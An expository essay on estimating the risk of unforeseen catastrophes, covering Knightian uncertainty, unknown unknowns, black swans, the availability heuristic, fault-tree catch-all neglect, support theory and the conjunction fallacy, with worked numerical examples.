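# Estimating the risk of catastrophes nobody has foreseen

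## What makes a catastrophe unforeseen

An unforeseen catastrophe is a disaster whose kind or mechanism had not occurred to the people judging the risk beforehand. The idea matters most when estimating very large dangers such as wars, pandemics and failures of new technology. The most extreme are existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. An analyst usually starts by listing the ways the disaster could happen, then gives each a probability and combines them. A danger missing from the list gets no probability, so the analyst has in practice treated it as impossible.

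Economists, psychologists, statisticians and philosophers have worked on parts of this problem. Their vocabularies overlap, and several terms that sound interchangeable mean different things.

### Risk and uncertainty

The usual starting point is a distinction that the American economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He reserved "risk" for cases in which people know, by calculation or from past records, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not know this, generally because the situation is so close to unique that no one can assemble such a group.

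Knight gave three examples in an earlier chapter of *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. We can calculate the chance of rolling a six on a perfect die without throwing it, but an insurer has to count fires to estimate the chance that a building will burn. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can use neither method, because too few decisions are similar enough to count. He still arrives at something like odds and forms an opinion of how far to trust them. Knight accepted this and denied only that the resulting figure measures anything in the way a fire rate does.

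Champagne makers lose a steady share of their bottles to bursting, so they count the loss as an ordinary cost. Insurance turns fire losses into a regular cost too, by pooling many owners. Pooling doesn't help against a single disaster that would hit everyone. Knight made a similar point when he remarked that a sensible person hardly ever treats a decision as wholly isolated, except perhaps when his entire fortune or his life is at stake.

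The British economist John Maynard Keynes took a more radical view, arguing, also in 1921, that some probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs of them cannot even be ranked. For example, a walker who sees a high barometer and black clouds may have no rational basis for judging rain more likely, less likely, or exactly as likely as no rain. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) contrasted roulette with the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, for which he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". He added that people must still act, and that they manage this partly by largely ignoring future changes whose character they know nothing about.

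The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in a review of Keynes's theory, thought that Keynes had exaggerated the difficulty of attaching numbers to probabilities (Ramsey 1922). Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti went on to treat probability as a person's degree of belief, revealed by the bets that person would accept. On this view, everyone can have a probability for a European war, but they should keep their probabilities consistent to avoid a guaranteed loss, which gamblers call a Dutch book. For example, someone who pays 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if war comes, and another 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it does not, has spent £1.20 to receive £1.

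Ramsey's betting argument largely won in economics. The British economist John Kay regrets this in his 2020 article *Radical Uncertainty* and answers that rational people simply decline to bet on most things. That reply seems too hasty for catastrophes, since a government that builds no shelters has in effect taken one side of a bet. A limit more relevant to unforeseen events is that a bet needs a description of what it is about. Ramsey's approach can yield a number for a European war, and perhaps for "something else goes wrong", but not for a specific danger that nobody has described.

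### When the list is incomplete

Knight and Keynes were mostly concerned with events they could name. Later writers coined terms for worse situations. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND Corporation study on planning decades ahead, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) defined deep uncertainty as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into it, and the value of the possible outcomes. Unlike Knight's definition, theirs covers disagreement between people, including disputes about values. They also warned that factors hard to imagine from today's experience may dominate the long-term future. Still, deep uncertainty can exist even when every possibility has been listed. For example, two engineers might agree on the five ways a dam can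 fail but disagree about the odds of each. Ambiguity is the narrower term for cases where only the probabilities of listed possibilities are in doubt.

Kay and King (2020) write in *Radical Uncertainty* that "we often do not even know the kinds of things that might happen." They distinguish radical uncertainty from the "long tail" of a known distribution, which contains events that are rare but well defined, such as a long losing streak at roulette. Their category is very broad and also includes vagueness, obscurity and badly posed problems. For studying unforeseen catastrophes, the useful part of this category is the state in which people cannot list all the relevant possibilities.

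Some scholars trace this idea to Knight. Townsend and colleagues (2024) interpret his "true uncertainty" as uncertainty about what is possible, and statistical uncertainty as uncertainty about what is actual. Knight gives this reading some support when he mentions, for completeness, occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. But he formally defines uncertainty by the lack of known frequencies, which is different from failing to think of a possibility.

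The best-known phrase for a missing possibility is "unknown unknown", which Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, used at a press briefing in February 2002. A journalist had asked him about reports that no direct link existed between Iraq's government and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. His reply, which he reproduces in his memoir *Known and Unknown*, distinguished known unknowns from unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". He gave the exact extent of Iran's nuclear programme as an example of a known unknown, because officials knew they lacked the answer and could look for it. With an unknown unknown, nobody knows there is a question to ask. Rumsfeld had heard a variant of the phrase in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both served on a commission on ballistic missiles. Its members worried that some intelligence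 briefers treated a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it was not happening. An unknown unknown is a single gap in knowledge, while radical uncertainty is the condition of having such gaps. Unknown unknowns can also be trivial or pleasant.

A black swan, by contrast, has to be important. The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularised the term, which comes from the birds that Europeans thought impossible until they reached Australia. *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan*, gives it three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". It has an extreme impact, good or bad. And after it happens, people construct explanations that make it look predictable.

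Readers disagree about how strictly to interpret the first attribute. Kay and King take black swans to be events that no one could have anticipated. Taleb insists in a footnote that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer's knowledge, and that looking for an "objective" black swan is the worst mistake his interpreters make. These are different concepts and worth keeping separate.

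### Four properties that people run together

An event is unprecedented if nothing of its kind has happened before. It is unforeseen if the people judging the risk had not thought of it, and unforeseeable if they could not have thought of it with the knowledge of their time. It is improbable if its chance of happening over some stated period is small. An event can have some of these properties without the others, although people often use the four words interchangeably, both in ordinary speech and in many discussions of black swans.

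| Event, and when someone judges it | Unprecedented? | Unforeseen? | Unforeseeable? | Improbable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of a very large asteroid, today | Yes, in human history | No | No | Yes, in any one century |
| Nuclear winter, in 1960 | Yes | Yes | Probably not entirely | Depends on the chance of nuclear war |
| A pandemic from a new virus, in 2019 | No | No | No | No, over several decades |

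No human society has recorded the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres across, the size of the one that struck at the end of the age of the dinosaurs, but astronomers understand the danger well and search for objects that could hit Earth. If such impacts happen about once in a hundred million years, the chance of one in any given century is about one in a million. Such an impact would be unprecedented in recorded history but not in the geological record.

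Nuclear winter, a severe cooling of the climate after a nuclear war, is close to the reverse case. Smoke from burning cities would cause it by rising high into the atmosphere and blocking sunlight. The United States built and used the first nuclear weapons in 1945, but the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks did not draw attention to the smoke until 1982. A group that included Carl Sagan modelled the cooling and named it in 1983. Governments had therefore planned for nuclear war for almost four decades without accounting for a potentially enormous consequence, though researchers still dispute how severe it would be.

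Scientists could probably have thought of nuclear winter in the 1950s, but they could not have estimated its size reliably, because the computer models this required came later. They knew that firestorms had consumed Hamburg and Hiroshima, and they had long suspected that volcanic dust cooled the weather. When responsible people fail to consider a possibility that the knowledge of their time allowed, their failure is usually called a failure of imagination. Blaming someone or trying to do better next time makes sense after such a failure, but not after an event that was truly unforeseeable.

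The case also shows that an unforeseen catastrophe is not necessarily a rare one. If the later models are roughly right, smoke from a full-scale nuclear war in 1962 would probably have caused severe cooling, although nobody had yet assigned that outcome any probability. People may not expect an event because it seldom happens or because they have not understood how the world works, and Taleb's shorthand for his first attribute, "rarity", blurs the two reasons.

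### Foreseen by whom, and under what description

Whether an event was foreseen also depends on whose foresight is meant. Rumsfeld calls the attacks of 11 September 2001 perhaps the most horrific unknown unknown that America has experienced. Taleb calls them a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators, who had planned them. Foresight can also differ within an organisation, since an engineer in a ministry may describe a danger in a memo that nobody with authority reads. For judging the quality of a risk estimate, the relevant people are those who made it.

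A harder problem is that whether a catastrophe counts as foreseen depends on how specifically it is described. Kay uses the coronavirus pandemic to argue against putting probabilities on everything. He writes that a pandemic was widely anticipated, and that he and King had written that the world must expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. Yet he thinks it makes no sense to ask for the probability that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019.

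The twentieth century had three influenza pandemics, or about 0.03 a year. If an outbreak is equally likely to begin in any month, and each city's chance of being the origin matches its share of the world's population (about one in 700 for Wuhan), then the chance of a pandemic starting in Wuhan in a particular December is 0.03 ÷ 12 ÷ 700, or roughly one in 280,000. The assumptions are crude, and Kay would call the result a made-up number. But it shows that the same event can be likely within a few decades under one description and very unlikely under another. Whether an event was foreseen also depends on how it is described, since epidemiologists foresaw "a pandemic from a new virus" but no one foresaw the particular outbreak.

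A catastrophe can also be unforeseen when a known technology causes it in a new way. In 1960, no one had foreseen that smoke from a nuclear war could ruin harvests in countries that were never bombed, even though people already knew that such a war could devastate civilisation. Similarly, scientists who were already worried about damage to the ozone layer did not predict the hole that opened over Antarctica.

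This makes it hard to use a count of past unforeseen catastrophes as a guide to the future. Experts had foreseen practically all of the worst disasters of the last hundred years under headings as broad as "war", "disease" and "industrial accident", but practically none if the heading must state the date, the place and the chain of causes. The historian's choice of heading can therefore move the share of surprises from nearly zero to nearly one hundred per cent. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight identified the root of the problem, which is that people can always form classes if they accept a loose enough idea of similarity.

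A partial remedy is to choose the categories of catastrophe before looking at the historical record, and to divide them according to the precautions they require. By that test, nuclear winter was a real surprise. Planners who expect blast and fallout build shelters and stock them for some weeks, but planners who expect failed harvests need food for years, and so do neutral countries on the other side of the world. The start date of a pandemic would not count as a surprise, because hospitals need much the same supplies in any month. People will disagree about which precautions matter, so the remedy leaves some room for choice, but much less than before.

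The level of description also affects whether an omission leaves a cause off the list or makes the estimate for a listed cause wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst in 1960 puts the chance of a large nuclear war before 2000 at 10 per cent and judges, from blast and fallout alone, that one such war in ten would destroy civilisation. Her estimate of the danger is 1 per cent. If smoke in fact raises the share to three in ten, the estimate should have been 3 per cent. Nuclear war was already on her list of causes, but she had not foreseen this mechanism when she assessed it. A catch-all entry for "something not on this list" could still have missed it. If she meant the catch-all to cover unknown effects of nuclear war as well, she would have to avoid counting them twice.

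Her position was also harder than this example suggests, because the example relies on what scientists learned later. No one can give an example of a catastrophe that is currently unforeseen, because describing it would mean foreseeing it. Formal models of unawareness try to represent this problem, which ordinary probability theory avoids by taking the list of possibilities as given. A working analyst can't avoid it, because she has to state a total risk that includes dangers she has not thought of, and she can't examine any of them when deciding how much to add.

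## Availability: judging danger by what comes to mind

An analyst listing dangers has to begin with the ones she can think of, and people judging a single danger also seem to rely on what comes to mind. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named the habit in *Availability* and ran the first experiments on it. One of their examples is a person who estimates the local divorce rate by recalling divorces among her acquaintances. The method usually works, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. But fame and vividness also make things easier to recall, which makes estimates less accurate.

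Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five appear more often in third place, but 105 people thought first place was more common for most of the letters, presumably because it is easier to search memory for words by their first letter. In another experiment, people listened to the names of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Those asked to recall the names remembered, on average, 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the rest. Of 99 other listeners asked which sex had more names on the list, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names.

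The letter study has not held up well. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) tested a wider set of letters in German and found that people's estimates followed the true frequencies, though pulled towards the average, rather than how easily words came to mind. Tversky and Kahneman had chosen their five letters from the minority of consonants that are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, so a general pull towards the average could have looked like a failure of memory search. The effect of famous names seems more reliable, and McKelvie (1997) reproduced it.

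Tversky and Kahneman tested judgments about letters and names, which people can count. They discussed one-off events only in their closing discussion, without an experiment. They suggested that people judging such an event try to construct a story that leads to it, and treat the event as very unlikely or impossible if no plausible story comes to mind. This conjecture is the part of their theory that matters most for catastrophes without precedent.

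### Forty-one causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) ran the best-known test on real dangers, reported in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, 106 pairs of causes of death and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans and by what factor. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 per cent of the students and 23 per cent of the League members judged strokes deadlier. The students also judged tornadoes deadlier than asthma, which killed about twenty times as many people.

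Other students directly estimated the yearly number of deaths from each of 41 causes. One group had a reference point, the 50,000 yearly deaths from motor accidents. The table shows some of that group's results, averaged as geometric means so that a few enormous guesses don't dominate.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year, United States | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
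| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The students overestimated deaths from causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from more common ones. Availability may not be the main reason. A second group, told only that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, gave lower estimates for most causes. People probably started from the number they were given and didn't move far enough from it.

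Availability better explains the differences between causes of similar size. Diabetes killed about twice as many people as homicide, but the students estimated that it killed only a quarter as many. They still underestimated homicide by more than half. So in this study, the popular claim that people overestimate dramatic dangers is true of homicide only relative to less dramatic dangers of about the same size.

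Lichtenstein and colleagues warned 30 students that publicity and memorability distort such judgements and asked them to resist the distortion, but these students did no better overall than students who had not been warned.

People's absolute estimates of danger deserve less trust than their rankings. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked people how deadly various conditions were in four formally equivalent ways. People ranked the conditions similarly each time, but their absolute estimates varied enormously. This is a problem for judging catastrophes, because the right precautions depend on whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million, and you can't tell which from a ranking.

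The botulism figure also does not show that people exaggerate rare catastrophes in general. The researchers left out obscure causes and causes whose toll fluctuates a lot from year to year, and the second exclusion would rule out most catastrophes. The students also judged only causes that somebody had already named for them.

### What newspapers report

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the news was partly to blame. They went through 184 days of a local newspaper from 1975 and found that 19 of the 41 causes of death never appeared, including diabetes and breast cancer. The newspaper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common.

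Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic extended the count in 1979 to two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States, covering alternate months of one year. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the newspapers carried about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease. The correlation between the deaths that newspapers reported and the deaths that people estimated was about 0.70. With the actual death tolls held constant, it was 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues warned that the correlation might arise because editors print what their readers already worry about.

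These findings became a textbook example of availability, but the finding that people overestimate dramatic deaths has replicated poorly. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched 816 articles and found only two later datasets that measured both news coverage and people's estimates for most of the same causes of death, one from Germany with 45 participants and one from Switzerland with 85. The media over-represented dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people overestimated those deaths relative to less dramatic ones only in the American data from 1978. Taking the three datasets together, the results were about seven times more probable if drama made no difference to people's errors than if it did.

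Deaths among people's own friends, relatives and acquaintances predicted their estimates much better. Pachur concludes that people rely on the examples they remember but discount those they know only from the media. These findings call for caution because the samples were small, Pachur had helped to collect both European datasets, and he compared ranks, which can hide large errors in the estimates themselves. Still, the common view that the news distorts people's sense of how often things kill has much less evidence behind it than its fame suggests.

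If Pachur is right, people could underestimate unprecedented catastrophes even more than the older view implies. People who judge a risk by recalling cases among their acquaintances, rather than from films and news reports, will recall nobody killed by a large asteroid and might take this as a sign of safety. This is an extrapolation, because none of these studies covered an event that had never happened.

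### Floods that nobody remembers

Geographers had already noticed something similar on American flood plains. In a study published in 1962, Robert Kates attributed much of the difficulty of improving flood control to "the inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred", a phrase that Slovic and colleagues quote. He observed that people seemed to worry only about losses up to the level of recent floods. They knew that their land flooded but had not foreseen a flood larger than any they remembered. Memories can also fade. Slovic and colleagues note that earthquake insurance sales rise sharply after an earthquake and then steadily decline.

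Taleb calls this error the Lucretius problem in *Antifragile* (2012). The name comes from the Roman poet, whom Taleb paraphrases as saying that a fool believes the tallest mountain in the world is as tall as the tallest one he has seen. Taleb objects to treating the worst event on record as the worst case to prepare for. That event was itself worse than anything before it, so anyone who had followed the same rule earlier would have been unprepared.

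A simple calculation shows how weak a limit the record provides. Suppose that the climate is stable and that each year's largest flood is independent of the others. Over a run of years, any year is then as likely as any other to have the largest flood. If a resident remembers the past *n* years and plans for the next *m*, the chance that she will see a flood larger than any she remembers is

*m* ÷ (*n* + *m*).

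If people remember the past 30 years and are planning for the next 30, the chance of a flood larger than any they remember is one half. Even with a century of records, the chance of a new record is 30 ÷ 130, or about 23 per cent. The formula doesn't show how much larger the new flood will be. For some hazards a new record is usually only slightly worse than the old one, but for others, such as wars, it can be many times worse.

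Protection against small floods can strengthen this error. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) summarises findings on this from *The Environment as Hazard* (Burton, Kates and White, 1978). Dams and levees make floods rarer, but apparently also give people a false sense of security, so they take fewer precautions. Each remaining flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly damage rises.

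Suppose a town loses $1 million in a flood every five years, an average of $200,000 a year. A levee then reduces the floods to one every fifty years. People build houses and shops behind it, and the next flood costs $20 million. The average loss is now $400,000 a year, although most residents will go decades without seeing a flood.

The psychological part of this explanation is less certain than the arithmetic. People may build behind a levee because the land has become more useful, or because they expect the government to pay for flood damage, so rising losses alone don't show that anyone misjudged the risk.

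Yudkowsky extends the argument to human extinction, which he thinks people may underestimate because humanity has never experienced it. The analogy with floods is reasonable for memory, but people can also imagine events they have never experienced, and many novels and films depict the end of the world. Whether people underestimate extinction therefore depends partly on how imagining an event affects their estimate of its probability.

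### Ease of recall and the effect of imagining

Someone recalling past disasters notices how many she remembers and how hard it is to remember them. Both could influence her judgement of the danger. The experiment with famous names could not separate the two effects, because people recall famous names more easily and also recall more of them.

Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1991) tested whether people judge by how many examples they recall or by how easily the examples come to mind. They asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and then to rate how assertive they were. Twelve examples are better evidence of assertiveness than six, but they are much harder to recall. The people asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that they were not very assertive.

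Later work supports this result, but with a smaller and less consistent effect, and ease of recall seems to be one influence among several. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) combined 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect, but estimated that selective publication had inflated it by up to a third. The feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of the effect. Yeager and colleagues (2019) did not find the full pattern of the original experiment in a representative sample of American adults.

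If this finding extends to catastrophes, people's judgment of the risk could depend on how many dangers an analyst asks them to name. Someone asked for twelve ways in which civilisation might collapse may run out of ideas after seven and conclude from the difficulty that collapse is unlikely. If she is asked for only three, she will finish quickly and may feel more worried, even though she has listed fewer dangers.

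Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that people tended to think the victory they had imagined was more likely, even though imagining it gave them no new information about the voters.

Picturing an event may not be enough to make it seem more likely. Levi and Pryor (1987) ran a similar experiment on a televised debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. Thinking about reasons a candidate might win shifted people's predictions, but merely picturing him winning did not. If this holds generally, a film about a pandemic should raise people's estimates of the risk mostly when it gives them a believable account of how the pandemic starts and spreads.

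In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues published an experiment on how imagining an unfamiliar danger affects people's estimates of its risk. They told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read that it caused easily imagined symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others read about symptoms that are hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Some students in each group then had to imagine having the disease. Compared with students who had only read the description, those who imagined the easy symptoms gave higher estimates of their chance of catching the disease, and those who tried to imagine the hard ones gave lower estimates.

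So asking people to imagine a danger does not reliably correct for complacency. If the danger is abstract, they may fail to picture it and become more complacent than before. A planner who was told about nuclear winter in 1960, for example, might have found it easy to picture a burning city but hard to picture a fall in temperature that ruined harvests on another continent. However, the students were judging a minor illness, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be for a catastrophe.

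Slovic and colleagues use an example from the 1970s to illustrate how discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more dangerous, whatever the evidence shows. Scientists working on recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genetic material from different organisms, publicly raised the remote possibility that new organisms might escape and cause contamination. Speculation multiplied, the most frightening scenarios received the most publicity, and leading researchers soon regretted mentioning the risk. Slovic and colleagues' interpretation assumes that the public's earlier level of concern was roughly right, but most people had been calm because they had never heard of the danger.

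Availability can therefore push estimates of danger up or down. It tends to raise them for dangers that are vivid or familiar from experience, and perhaps for those that are much reported, though the evidence on news coverage is mixed. It tends to lower them for dangers that are hard to picture or larger than anything in memory. Correcting an estimate for availability requires asking how easily the people who made it could picture the danger. The extreme case is a danger nobody has thought of, because people who never try to picture it can't notice that it is hard to picture and realize they are missing something.

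## Causes left off the list and scenarios with too much detail

An analyst can set aside some probability for dangers she hasn't thought of by ending her list with a catch-all entry. This helps only if people assign that entry enough probability, and the best-known evidence on whether they do comes from an experiment about a car that won't start.

### The car that won't start

Engineers often draw a fault tree, a diagram that puts a failure at the top and groups its possible causes into branches below. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people such a tree for a car that fails to start. It had seven main branches: a flat battery, a faulty starting system, a faulty ignition system, a faulty fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism or other mischief, and "all other problems". Each branch listed more specific causes.

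Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which the CIA published for its analysts, describes how experienced mechanics did. One group saw the full tree, imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start, and estimated how many belonged under each branch. A second group did the same with a tree missing three main branches. The second group should have counted all the cars from those branches under "all other problems", but that entry grew by only half as much as it should have. Non-mechanics did much worse.

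Suppose, for example, that the first group puts 40 cars under the three branches in question and 10 under "all other problems". The second group should then put 50 cars under "all other problems", a rise of 40. If the entry rises by only 20, it reaches 30, and the second group has put the other 20 cars under the branches still on the page.

Expertise therefore reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later test with pruned fault trees, people who knew more about the subject came closer than people who knew less but again adjusted too little for the missing causes.

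The mechanics' error was measured against other mechanics' answers, not repair records, so the comparison shows that the two groups' answers were inconsistent but not which group was closer to the truth. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when it was presented as two separate branches. The full tree may therefore have led people to exaggerate the causes it named, just as the short tree led them to neglect the causes it left out.

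How to correct a catch-all that grows too little depends on why it does so. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first, availability, is that people may fail to think of causes that nobody has named for them. The second, ambiguity (unrelated to ambiguity about probabilities), is that people may be unsure where a cause belongs and file it under one of the remaining branches. For example, a flat battery could pass for a fault in the starting system if the tree has no branch for batteries. The third, credibility, is that people may trust that whoever drew the tree included every important cause, which would make a small catch-all a reasonable inference.

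To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was. They also observed separately how people came up with causes and how they sorted them into categories. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to such estimates and that unclear categories made it worse, but they could trace none of the shortfall to credibility. If they are right, analysts can't protect themselves by drawing up their own lists, because they will still struggle to think of what they left off, even though they aren't trusting someone else's list.

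Judging the risk of a catastrophe is harder than the mechanics' task. The mechanics knew that the car had failed, so their numbers had to add up to 100, and any car they took out of one branch had to go into another. A catastrophe may never happen, so a forgotten cause can drop out of the estimate altogether. The mechanics could also draw on years of repairs, but there is no similar record of why civilisations like ours collapse. I expect estimates for the catch-all category to be even further off in such cases, but the experiments don't test this.

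### Support theory

Results like these led to a general account of how wording affects judgements of probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, written *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is then

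P(A rather than B) = *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

If A has a support of 30 and B has a support of 10, the person judges A to be 75 per cent likely and B 25 per cent likely. With only two descriptions, the probabilities always add up to 100 per cent. Problems arise when one description covers several possibilities.

"An accident", for example, covers traffic accidents, drowning and electrocution without naming any of them. Brenner and Koehler describe this as an implicit disjunction, while "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" is an explicit one. Both descriptions refer to the same event, but the explicit one usually gets more support, perhaps because it reminds people of causes they had overlooked or makes them pay more attention to each. This rise in judged probability is the unpacking effect. If A consists of two parts, A₁ and A₂, that can't both be true, support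 theory holds that

*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁ or A₂) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂).

So support can rise when people see the parts named in a single question, and rise further when they judge each part separately and somebody adds up the answers.

The theory gives a simple explanation of why the catch-all gets too little. Suppose an engineer hears that a dam has failed and has to judge why. In her mind, a flood has a support of 30, a weak foundation 20, and water seeping through the wall 20. She has only a vague sense of other causes, so "something else" gets 10. She therefore judges the probability of something else to be

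10 ÷ (30 + 20 + 20 + 10) = 12.5 per cent.

A colleague then reminds her of earthquakes, jammed gates and landslides into the reservoir. She gives each of these a support of 10, for a total of 30, and now judges the probability of something other than her three original causes to be

30 ÷ (30 + 20 + 20 + 30) = 30 per cent.

Nothing about the dam has changed, and she already knew that earthquakes can break dams. She still needs a new catch-all for causes neither of them has thought of, and she can't unpack that one in the same way.

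Tversky and Koehler also found that these inconsistencies were smaller when people judged frequencies than when they judged probabilities. This suggests asking "how many of 100 such dams?" instead of "how likely?". But the mechanics already gave their answers as numbers of cars out of 100, so this wording is at best a partial remedy.

The theory describes how answers change with the wording but gives no way to tell which answer is more accurate, so it would also be a mistake to treat the longer description as the correct one. An analyst who divides one danger into ten parts and leaves another whole may raise her estimate of the first without having learned anything about it.

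### When naming causes lowers an estimate

Later experiments found cases where unpacking has the opposite effect. Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" to be less likely than death from "disease". Both descriptions cover the same deaths, but when people read "disease" they seem to think mainly of typical examples such as cancer and heart disease. Naming less typical diseases draws their attention away from these, and adding "any other disease" doesn't bring it back. Naming typical examples had no clear effect in the same experiments, so the unpacking effect is less reliable than the original theory suggested.

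Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, had already found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone. This can't be right, because "A or B" is true whenever A is. The errors looked like averaging, and didn't come from misreading the phrase as "A or B, but not both". For example, someone who gives one danger a 10 per cent chance and another 2 per cent might put the chance of either at about 6 per cent, although it can't be less than 10.

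So a longer list of catastrophes won't always make people more worried. If an analyst adds supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts to a list headed by nuclear war, her readers may judge the whole list less likely than nuclear war alone. Asking for a separate estimate of each danger and combining the estimates avoids this problem, but the unpacking effect can then inflate the total.

### A Soviet invasion of Poland

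A forecaster can also go wrong by describing a danger in too much detail. Every extra detail rules out some of the ways a scenario could come true, so the probability that A and B both happen can't be greater than the probability that A happens. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge the more detailed scenario more probable.

In the standard example, Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes a fictional woman, Linda, as outspoken, bright and concerned with social justice. Most people ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". Critics have suggested that people read the shorter statement as "a bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their ranking reasonable.

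That objection is weaker against Tversky and Kahneman's work on forecasts, because each participant saw only one version of the question. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this complete suspension would also happen, both in 1983. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high, for the invasion and suspension together.

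Students showed a similar pattern with a natural disaster. One group estimated a 2.2 per cent chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Another group estimated a 3.1 per cent chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion of Poland a 2 per cent chance and thinks relations would break down in 20 per cent of such cases. The chance of both is 0.4 per cent, but if she thinks of the 20 per cent first, she may overestimate it.

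To test the importance of a causal link, they asked students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer was chosen by 58 per cent. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, the share making the error fell to 29 per cent.

People who cite the Polish result often miss that different forecasters answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted herself. The averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong. The forecasters who gave the higher estimate may have been misled by a good story, or those who gave the lower one may have failed to think of an invasion, which is the same kind of omission as the mechanics' missing branches. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is almost no evidence about whether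 0.14 or 0.47 per cent was the better estimate.

A scenario can therefore correct one error while causing another. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was possible, but could be highly misleading as the main way of assigning probabilities. This seems right to me. A story about an invasion is a good reason to add invasion to the list, but how convincing the story feels is a poor guide to its probability.

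Misplaced detail can also affect spending. Yudkowsky cites a 1993 study by Johnson and colleagues of business students who were about to travel to Bangkok. On average, the students would pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights, and $7.44 for the entire trip. Yudkowsky worries that people would similarly pay more to prevent one vivid catastrophe than to build defences against many, including those nobody has thought of.

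### Seven dangers and seven safeguards

A vivid story usually describes only one of the many ways a catastrophe could happen. Yudkowsky points out that human extinction in the next century could result from any known danger or from something nobody foresaw, so its probability depends on all of them together. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen, and to overestimate the chance that several likely things will all happen.

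If seven independent dangers each have a 10 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. The chance that at least one occurs is therefore about 52 per cent. The same calculation applies to a plan that needs seven independent safeguards, each 90 per cent reliable. The chance that all seven hold is about 48 per cent, so the plan is slightly more likely to fail than to work.

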